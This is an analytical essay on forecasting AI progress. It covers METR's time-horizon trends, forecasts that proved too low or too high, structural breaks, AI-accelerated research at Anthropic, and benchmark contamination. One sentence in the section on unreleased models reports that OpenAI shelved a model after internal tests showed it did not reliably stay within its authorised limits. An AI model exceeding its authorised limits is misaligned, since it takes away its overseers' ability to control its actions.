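Later analysts have published shorter doubling times. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated separate rates for 2024 and the first part of 2025. METR (2026) then recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks. The table converts each doubling time into annual growth.

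| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| August 2025 | 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| August 2025 | 2025, to August | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| January 2026, old tasks | since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026, new tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
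| January 2026, new tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The drop in doubling time is partly real and partly a result of the new tasks, which stretch the scale for some models. METR cautions against comparing the old and new rates since 2019 because it did not retest the pre-2023 models.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The article gives the doubling time in METR's original chart as four months, but the original figure was seven. Four months is closer to METR's later estimate for models since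 2023.

### Results that change after the forecast

The result used to score a forecast can also be revised later. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes. With the new tasks, the estimate for the same model rose to 214 minutes. Extending the seven-month trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes gives a forecast of about 104 minutes for GPT-5's release date. The old estimate is about a third higher than that forecast, and the new one is about twice as high.

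Growth rates seem more stable than the horizons. METR's analysis treats the human time for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, presumably because the times from successful attempts understate the difficulty of tasks that some people fail. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

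If all the task lengths are wrong by the same factor, the error doesn't change the growth rate, so a forecast such as "the horizon will double twice by next February" is easier to check than "the horizon will be 12 hours". ErnestScribbler notes that the doubling time would also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because their faster times would make those tasks look too short. He could not test this with the public data.

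### A forecast withdrawn after seven weeks

On January 14, 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster than that trend. She put a 20% chance on a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance on one above about 40.

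On March 5 she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. The new estimate for Opus 4.6 was not enough to establish this on its own, because its range of 5.3 to 66 hours includes both her low and high figures. However, if the horizon was 12 hours in February, it would reach about 36 hours by the end of December even at the old rate of doubling every seven months, and faster growth would take it well past 40.

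Other evidence supported the same conclusion. METR's set contained 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. She also cites agents that had built a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect and the agents worked from very precise specifications. She concluded that agents were unlikely to be failing half of all 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year. This judgement has not yet been scored as a forecast, but Cotra made it after adjusting the trend upward and finding the adjustment too small.

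### Forecasts that expected too much

At least one forecast overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. It forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. Aaron Staley noted in a comment on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that the best score that August was about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out. The gain of about 11 points was roughly half the 21 points forecast. The following January, Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% was still below 85%.

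Another commenter in the thread doubted that any model would reach the scenario's projected time horizon by the end of 2025. The scenario's faster-than-exponential curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by then, while GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes in August. METR later estimated the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at only a little over an hour.

Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, had also thought progress might be very fast in 2025, because developers were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. He thought this might bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was then estimated at just over a quarter of that. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jump.

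His revised rate, a doubling every 135 days, then turned out to be somewhat slow. It gives 5.8 hours for February 2026 if we start from GPT-5's original estimate, and 9.1 hours if we start from the revised one. Both are below METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, though within its range. A model that passed eight hours had arrived six months after the fast forecast failed.

When forecasts were wrong in 2026, they were more often too low. In November, METR published a partly redacted study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the study's main estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz contrasts this with Greenblatt's expectation of a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year,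 and considers the result several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

This is weaker evidence against Greenblatt than the two figures suggest. METR's estimate covers faster progress from all causes, and METR attributes most but not all of it to AI's contribution to research. The estimate also depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed. Someone with only the public record could therefore judge the same forecast differently.

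In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues the opposite, that both *AI 2027* and extensions of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Part of his evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

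These figures support Naam about the level. METR's 50% horizon had reached 12 hours in February, yet eight months later OpenAI's agents still failed most of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. The figures support him less on growth, because the agents did better on those tasks in October (35%) than on tasks half as long in March (23%). At that fairly low success rate, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. Naam's claim of much slower growth concerns an 80% success rate and the period from June to October. Progress could be much faster at one success rate than at another, so *AI 2027* might be roughly right about one and badly wrong about the other.

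### Errors in months

Errors in percentage points are hard to compare with errors in hours, but each forecast also implies a date for the actual result. For example, the low curve of Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 54% in January 2026 and 90% in January 2028. An S-curve through those two points reaches Opus 4.5's score of 77% in about January 2027, a year after the model achieved it. The table does the same for the other forecasts.

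| Result | Forecast date | Actual date | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% on SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | January 2027 | by January 2026 | at least 12 months late |
| 12-hour horizon, seven-month doubling | March 2027 | February 2026 | 13 months late |
| 81% on SWE-bench Verified, best scaffold | October 2025 | by January 2026 | up to 3 months early |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, *AI 2027* | August 2025 | after January 2026 | at least 5 months early |
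| 8-hour horizon, fast progress in 2025 | August 2025 | by February 2026 | up to 6 months early |

The time-horizon forecast that was wrong by a factor of nearly four and the benchmark-score forecast that was wrong by 23 points were both about a year late, so neither quantity was clearly easier to predict. Forecasting a percentage near the top of a benchmark looks safer than it is, because a forecast of 87% can be at most 13 points too low. A time horizon has no upper limit, and small differences in growth rate soon become large differences in hours.

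The direction of the error depended more on what the forecaster assumed. Forecasters who extended an average, most of it from before reasoning models, predicted dates about a year too late, while those who expected a sharp acceleration in 2025 predicted dates some months too early. A forecast midway between the two would have been more accurate than either, but five results from a single period are far too few to establish a rule. The forecast for the best scaffolds had the smallest error, and it used the data closest to the quantity being forecast, the highest public scores.

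Almost nothing is known about how accurate these forecasts are at longer range. The method Pimpale and colleagues chose was typically off by about 10 points in their short backtest. A year ahead, it missed by 6 points on one curve and 23 on the other. The projections for 2028 have not yet been checked against results.

### Which forecasts anyone can check

These forecasts are probably not a fair sample, because rapid progress can push results beyond what a benchmark can measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. Cotra's median of 24 hours was beyond that limit. An old benchmark is enough to test a forecast that progress will stall, but testing a forecast of very fast progress requires a new one, which may not use the same scale.

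Missing measurements also make forecasting harder. METR cautions against treating the results on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as a complete record of the most capable models. At one point, the recent models it listed without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR has limited staff, a test takes at least one or two weeks, and it publishes only estimates it is confident in. A model that is hard to measure because it is unusually capable may therefore be missing when forecasters need its result.

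People also have more reason to revisit a forecast that has gone wrong. Cotra returned to hers ten months before it was due because Opus 4.6 had surprised her. If the horizon had risen as expected, she would probably have waited until December, and fewer people would have read the result. This makes large errors look more common than they are. Very vague forecasts make errors look less common, because almost any result is consistent with them. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026, but their 95% range ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

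The forecasts are not independent, because the seven-month trend, Cotra's forecast, Greenblatt's eight-hour forecast and the time-horizon curve in *AI 2027* all use METR's measurements, which come from one set of tasks at a time. If those tasks suit AI unusually well or badly, all four forecasts will look right or wrong together.

Most of them also concern work that a computer can check. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Forecasters have no comparable series of past scores for such work, so even a good record on coding benchmarks would be weak evidence of how well they could predict it.

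## When the causes of progress change

The seven-month doubling time fit several years of data fairly well but greatly underestimated the next year's growth. A trend line shows how fast scores have risen but not why, so it can mislead as soon as the causes of progress change.

### Breaks, noise and new measuring instruments

A structural break is a lasting change in the rate of a trend because its causes have changed. In the simplest version, capability *y* follows one straight line until a date *T* and another afterwards:

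before *T*: *y* = *a* + *b* × *t*

after *T*: *y* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *j* + *d* × (*t* − *T*)

Here *j* is a one-off jump, which moves later models up by a fixed amount, and *d* is a change in slope. Only the change in slope makes a structural break, because its effect grows every year.

Suppose an index has risen by 8 points a year and should now stand at 100, but a new model scores 106. This might be luck, a one-off jump, or a doubling of the growth rate that began nine months ago. The forecasts differ greatly:

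| Explanation of the score of 106 | Expected score in one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 108 | 116 |
| One-off jump | 114 | 122 |
| Growth doubled nine months ago | 122 | 138 |

Analysts need results from several later models to distinguish these cases, and by then much of the forecast period has passed. Searching the data for a date when the slope changed is risky because almost any short, noisy series contains a date that looks like a break. It is safer to test whether a line with a break predicts results that the analyst did not use to fit it.

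A change in the benchmark itself, such as METR's new set of tasks, can also look like a break in the trend unless the forecaster has results for the same models on both versions.

### Lucas's argument

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas published *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Government advisers at the time fitted statistical relations to past data and used them to predict the effects of new policies. Past data suggested, for example, that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Lucas argued that a government could not rely on this relation to lower unemployment by permanently raising inflation. Workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and build it into wages and prices, and the relation would shift.

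In a simplified form of his notation,

next outcome = *F*(present state, policy action, *θ*)

where *θ* stands for the numbers that economists estimate from past data. They treated *θ* as fixed, but it partly reflects how people respond to the policy they expect. A new policy rule can therefore change *θ*, and estimates made under the old rule will then give wrong answers.

Lucas was writing about economic policy. The following application to AI benchmarks is an extension of his argument by analogy, not an established result:

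1. Capability trends depend partly on developers' choices, such as which skills to train, how much to spend and which models to release.
2. Those choices respond to incentives, including what customers buy, what rivals do and what governments allow.
3. Forecasters estimate a trend's slope from a period with particular incentives.
4. When the incentives change, developers choose differently, and their new choices change the slope.

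If all four premises hold, a good fit to past scores is little evidence of how fast scores will improve under new incentives. The first and third premises are hard to dispute. The fourth is the weakest, because scientific difficulty or the supply of chips may determine the rate of progress regardless of what developers want. Developers might also switch from one source of progress to another without changing the overall rate.

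Lucas accepted that the old relations could forecast well in the short run, but objected to using them to compare policies. By analogy, extending a capability trend by six months may be reasonable while incentives stay roughly the same. Using the same trend to estimate capability in 2028 is much less reasonable if governments restrict large training runs or customers stop paying for coding agents.

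His remedy was to model the things that a policy change doesn't affect, such as people's preferences and the available technology. A capability forecaster can similarly separate the contributions of training compute and algorithms, as Ho and colleagues did, and ask how the new incentives would affect each. This helps only if the relation between compute and capability is stable, which their data leave uncertain.

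### Reasoning models and the break of 2024

The best-documented change in the pace of progress came in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The later rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8.

The likely cause is reasoning models. The reinforcement learning used to train them is easiest where a computer can check the result, so developers had a reason to put more money into programming and mathematics.

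Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the break with four measures: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from the slowest, a single straight line, to the fastest, which reached infinity on a definite date. One of the eight used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

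They fitted each curve to the early data and used it to predict the later results, then added one more observation and repeated this. They ranked the curves by the average error of their predictions up to six months ahead. To see how fragile the ranking was, they left out individual observations, or blocks of them, and checked whether a different curve ranked first.

On three of the four measures, the two separate lines gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast. This result held whether the researchers counted only record-setting models or all the main releases from three large developers. But several curves with steadily accelerating growth did nearly as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for how fast it now is.

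The two-line model also depends on knowing that reasoning models exist, so nobody could have fitted the second line before OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. The test is therefore evidence that a break occurred, but it can't be used to predict the next one.

Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. This fits the argument from incentives, because progress sped up where developers had reason to invest. However, the evidence is thin because the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, too little to detect a break reliably.

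Epoch AI also points out that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, allowed more inference compute and trained models to write out their reasoning. To predict how long the faster rate will last, a forecaster needs to know how much each change contributed to it, but the test cannot separate their effects.

### AI that helps to build AI

A second break could come from AI systems that speed up AI research. METR staff worked at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, for a study of the company. They examined scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, and held about fifteen interviews.

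METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that scores since October 2025 "have been growing at an estimated 1.9x the pre-October 2025 rate", with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies that the old one was about 15. Given the confidence interval, scores would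 rise by 23 to 43 points in a year if the new trend continued.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower industry-wide figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 is probably too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them less informative.

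METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. On that estimate, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because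 people had put little effort into answering and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

A twelvefold gain on some tasks is compatible with a doubling overall. If AI makes tasks that take up half of a project's time 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 54% of its former time, a speed-up of about 1.8. Output counts can also exaggerate overall gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

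METR (2026) had also surveyed users of AI tools earlier in the year. Users reported working three times as fast at the median, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of the increase in value, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated the benefits of AI.

METR gives several reasons its conclusion might be wrong. The index measures well-specified tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in other work. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Its progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. But automating more of the research could make progress even faster. METR reports that AI cannot yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although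 researchers described early signs of such contributions.

Outsiders can check little of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

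Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. But it is unclear which result would have suited the company better, since rapid progress may attract investors and also alarm regulators. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

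### The case against a second break

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above earlier Anthropic models, and in a short series one such model can make the whole trend look steeper. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered four explanations for the apparent acceleration, including a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research. He thought the most likely were a fluke or an unusually large one-off increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it may be about five times larger. A company can bring future progress forward by training one very large model, but it cannot repeat that jump every few months.

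Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggested that the jump might be temporary, and that Anthropic may have optimised more for its internal benchmarks than for those outsiders run. This would inflate its score relative to Epoch AI's independent tests.

Even if the public models show only a single jump, several unreleased models continued the steep rise, which is harder to explain as one jump. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos fitted the data well only if the slope also rose, to 1.63 times its earlier value. Infobae reports that Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because METR included newer, unreleased models. The latest internal models therefore strengthen a case for acceleration that already existed without them.

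In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist accepted that Anthropic had sped up but disputed the cause, arguing that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast after it introduced reasoning models, and they led the field for a while. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. This is visible in Epoch AI's public index, even without any internal models.

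If AI assistance had sped up progress on top of the speedup from reasoning models, one might expect the frontier to advance about four times as fast as before 2024. Nostalgebraist finds that the pace doubled only once at each company, and suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

METR's finding about compute does not clearly rule this out, because a company can move computing from one kind of training to another without increasing the total any faster. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 is also consistent with it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what sustained the faster rate during 2026, and the evidence that might settle it is largely redacted. The explanations lead to different forecasts:

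| Main cause of Anthropic's faster progress | Likely rate after 2026 |
|---|---|
| One unusually large model | Old rate, from a higher level |
| Late gains from reinforcement learning | New rate, until those gains run out |
| AI assistance with research | Rising further, unless something else limits research |

OpenAI's public models offer a partial test. OpenAI also uses AI in its research, so if this can double the rate of progress, those models should eventually show a second acceleration. If they don't, nostalgebraist's explanation would look stronger, although OpenAI might be using AI less effectively or keeping its best models private.

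### Models that stay inside the company

The public frontier includes only models that developers choose to release or let others test. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in METR's study, whose training ended between July and October 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) notes that the company planned to use Model 2 only internally, and that the model scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index. That is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year.

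By that measure, the public record was not far behind. But Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 mainly to help its own researchers and left out many general skills. If he is right, an index made of general benchmarks could understate how much the model speeds up research.

Changes in the delay between finishing a model and releasing it can also distort a trend. If the delay is constant, the public frontier lags but has the right slope. Suppose a company's best internal model improves by 15 points a year while the delay grows from one month to four. The public frontier then gains only about 11 points that year, because it covers nine months of progress in twelve. A forecaster would see a slowdown even though internal progress had continued at the same rate. If the company later cut the delay back to one month, the public frontier would show a similarly misleading acceleration.

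The models that matter most to a forecaster may be the most likely to be delayed or cancelled. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Such failures become more serious as models become more capable, so safety reviews may keep some of the strongest models out of the public record.

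Other incentives have the opposite effect. A company that wants to answer a rival's launch or impress investors has reason to publish an excellent score quickly, and less reason to publish a disappointing one. Public results can therefore overstate a company's typical progress even if they omit its best model.

How much this matters depends on the forecast. A business planning its purchases needs to know what it will be able to buy, which depends partly on release decisions. A regulator worried about dangerous activity inside a laboratory needs to know what the laboratory's most capable internal models can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how internal capability can differ from what is on sale. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already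 crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Limits on chips, power and reinforcement learning

Causes can weaken as well as strengthen. If developers cannot obtain enough chips or electricity, training compute will grow more slowly. The estimates by Ho and colleagues give a rough idea of the effect. They imply that training compute supplied 0.25 of the frontier's yearly gain of 0.55 capability units, which corresponds to about 4.4-fold growth in compute a year. Suppose the contribution from algorithms stays the same while compute growth slows:

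| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain in capability | Time for horizons to double |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4-fold | 0.55 | 4.1 months |
| Twofold | 0.42 | 5.4 months |
| None | 0.30 | 7.5 months |

On these figures, progress would slow by a little under half if compute stopped growing. The slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms. AI assistance could offset some of it by helping researchers choose and run those experiments more efficiently.

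METR saw no evidence of major limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data at Anthropic within the next 12 months. It was not confident in this assessment, which it had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the details. The finding covers only one company for one year, so it is of little use for forecasting 2030.

Reinforcement learning could run into a limit sooner, because its compute has grown partly by taking a larger share of all training compute. Suppose its share starts at 1% and total training compute grows fourfold every year. Raising the share to 10% in the first year multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 40, and raising it to 50% in the second year multiplies it by another 20. In the third year, even raising the share to 100% would multiply it by only 8, and after that it could grow no faster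 than the total. If capability gains depend on that growth, they will slow even though the technique still works and spending continues to rise.

The timing is hard to predict because developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. In Nostalgebraist's reading of the public index, OpenAI's faster rate of progress has stayed roughly constant since 2024, which is mild evidence against an early end. A new training method could also arrive before the old one stops producing gains.

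### Deliberate pauses

Developers can also slow down on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28 (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). On an index that rises by 15 points a year, a two-week delay amounts to about 0.6 points, too little to detect in a few noisy results. The delay shifts the trend line to the right without changing its slope. Chips that arrive during a pause can even allow faster work afterwards.

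Repeated pauses would slow progress for as long as they continued. This could happen if every new model required an extra three months of safety work that developers could not do alongside training. Such a requirement would be a structural break, so the trend from before it would be a poor guide to its effect.

A pause at one company also has less effect than a pause across the industry. If only the leader stops, the frontier rises again once a rival overtakes the leader's last model. The leader therefore risks losing customers for a modest gain in safety, which gives it a reason to resume early or to wait for its rivals to agree to a pause before starting one.

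Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to improve models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress cannot show whether the company followed its own advice, because most of the data came from before the call. If companies do slow down together, forecasts of rapid progress will have helped cause the slowdown, and may then look wrong because people acted on them.

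## What happens to a benchmark when developers aim at it

Commercial incentives affect what a benchmark score means as well as how fast capability grows. Developers quote scores to customers and investors, so they gain from a higher score even if the model is no more useful. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) quotes this and the better-known version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

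Lucas's argument, applied to AI, concerned how fast capability itself grows. Goodhart's law concerns the link between capability and the score, which one can write as

score = ability + distortion

Here "ability" means the score a model would get on fresh tasks of the same kind, with sound scoring and no special preparation. As with errors in task lengths, a constant distortion shifts the level of a trend but not its slope. A growing distortion makes the slope too steep, so the forecast error increases with every year of extrapolation.

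Scores can become distorted when test questions leak into the training data, when developers train on similar tasks or choose which results to publish, or when models exploit faults in the scoring. Writers often group these causes together. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists leaked data, benchmark-specific tricks and focused optimisation in one sentence as possible reasons for high scores. The causes affect trends differently, and a remedy for one may not fix the others.

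### Test questions in the training data

The internet text in a model's training data can include benchmark questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose that a share *L* of the questions has leaked, that the model gets all of those right, and that it solves a share *p* of the others. If the leaked questions are of ordinary difficulty, then

score = *p* + *L* × (1 − *p*)

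The second term is the distortion, which shrinks as the model improves because a better model would have solved more of the leaked questions anyway. If the leaked share *L* stays at 20% while ability rises from 40% to 60%, the score rises from 52% to 68%, a gain of 16 points instead of 20. Constant leakage therefore raises scores but slightly reduces the measured gain. But if none of the questions had leaked to the older model and 20% had leaked to the newer one, the score would rise from 40% to 68%, a gain of 28 points.

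Models trained after a benchmark is published may have seen its questions, which earlier models usually could not have. This leakage is likely to make the trend in scores too steep in the first years after publication and slightly too flat once nearly every model has seen the same questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) also argues that leakage makes the apparent rate of progress differ from the real one.

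SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from public software projects, offers direct evidence of leakage. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Those 31 are about 6% of the benchmark, a rough estimate of how much leaked knowledge could add to a score. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well, however.

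Leakage can begin before any fine-tuning. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some base models, which have had only their initial training, reproduced complete test questions and reference answers. When the researchers gave no credit for those questions, some models' scores fell substantially and their ranking changed. Giving no credit is too harsh as an estimate of ability, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. Excluding those questions from the score would be fairer, if they are about as hard as the rest.

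### Training on similar tasks

A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still prepare a model for the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find copies and close paraphrases. This guards against leakage, but the training tasks can still be the same kind of task as the test. Developers can also start preparing a model during its initial training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) presents a method that ranks documents by how closely they resemble benchmark examples, so that developers can train on the most similar ones.

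In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much this kind of preparation distorts comparisons between older and newer models. They tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They split the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the initial training.

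Newer models often have more training compute, so the team estimated their lead at equal compute by fitting

score = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N*

where *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is training compute, *c* marks the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The lead of the newer models is *θ*. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data and measured *θ* again. For MMLU, the data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 maths problems.

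| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before equal training | Lead after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 points | 0.5 points |
| GSM8K | 19.1 points | 0.5 points |

The remaining half point was not statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the extra training, presumably because the newer ones had already received much of it.

To check this explanation, the team fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, a lead similar to that of the newer models. The lead disappeared after both groups received the same further training.

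Another experiment tested whether the newer models' advantage came from task training or leaked answers. It used two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which evaluators usually score by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored this way, the newer models did no better than the older ones. When the team presented the same questions as a choice between lettered options, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at answering multiple-choice questions.

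Training models for a benchmark's task makes scores rise faster than capability while the practice is spreading among developers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the best scores at each level of compute for models released before and after November 2023. Giving all the models the same task training shrank the improvement to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Once all developers prepare their models equally thoroughly, task training should mostly stop affecting the rate of improvement, although scores will remain higher than they would be without it.

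Newer models' apparent advantage nearly vanished in a comparison that holds training compute constant, so a newer model trained with more compute would still score higher. Newer models were also often smaller for the same training compute, which makes them cheaper to run. Ho and colleagues attributed more than half of the frontier's yearly progress to better performance from the same training compute, and some of that improvement may have come from preparation for the benchmarks. The 56 models predate reasoning models, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current models.

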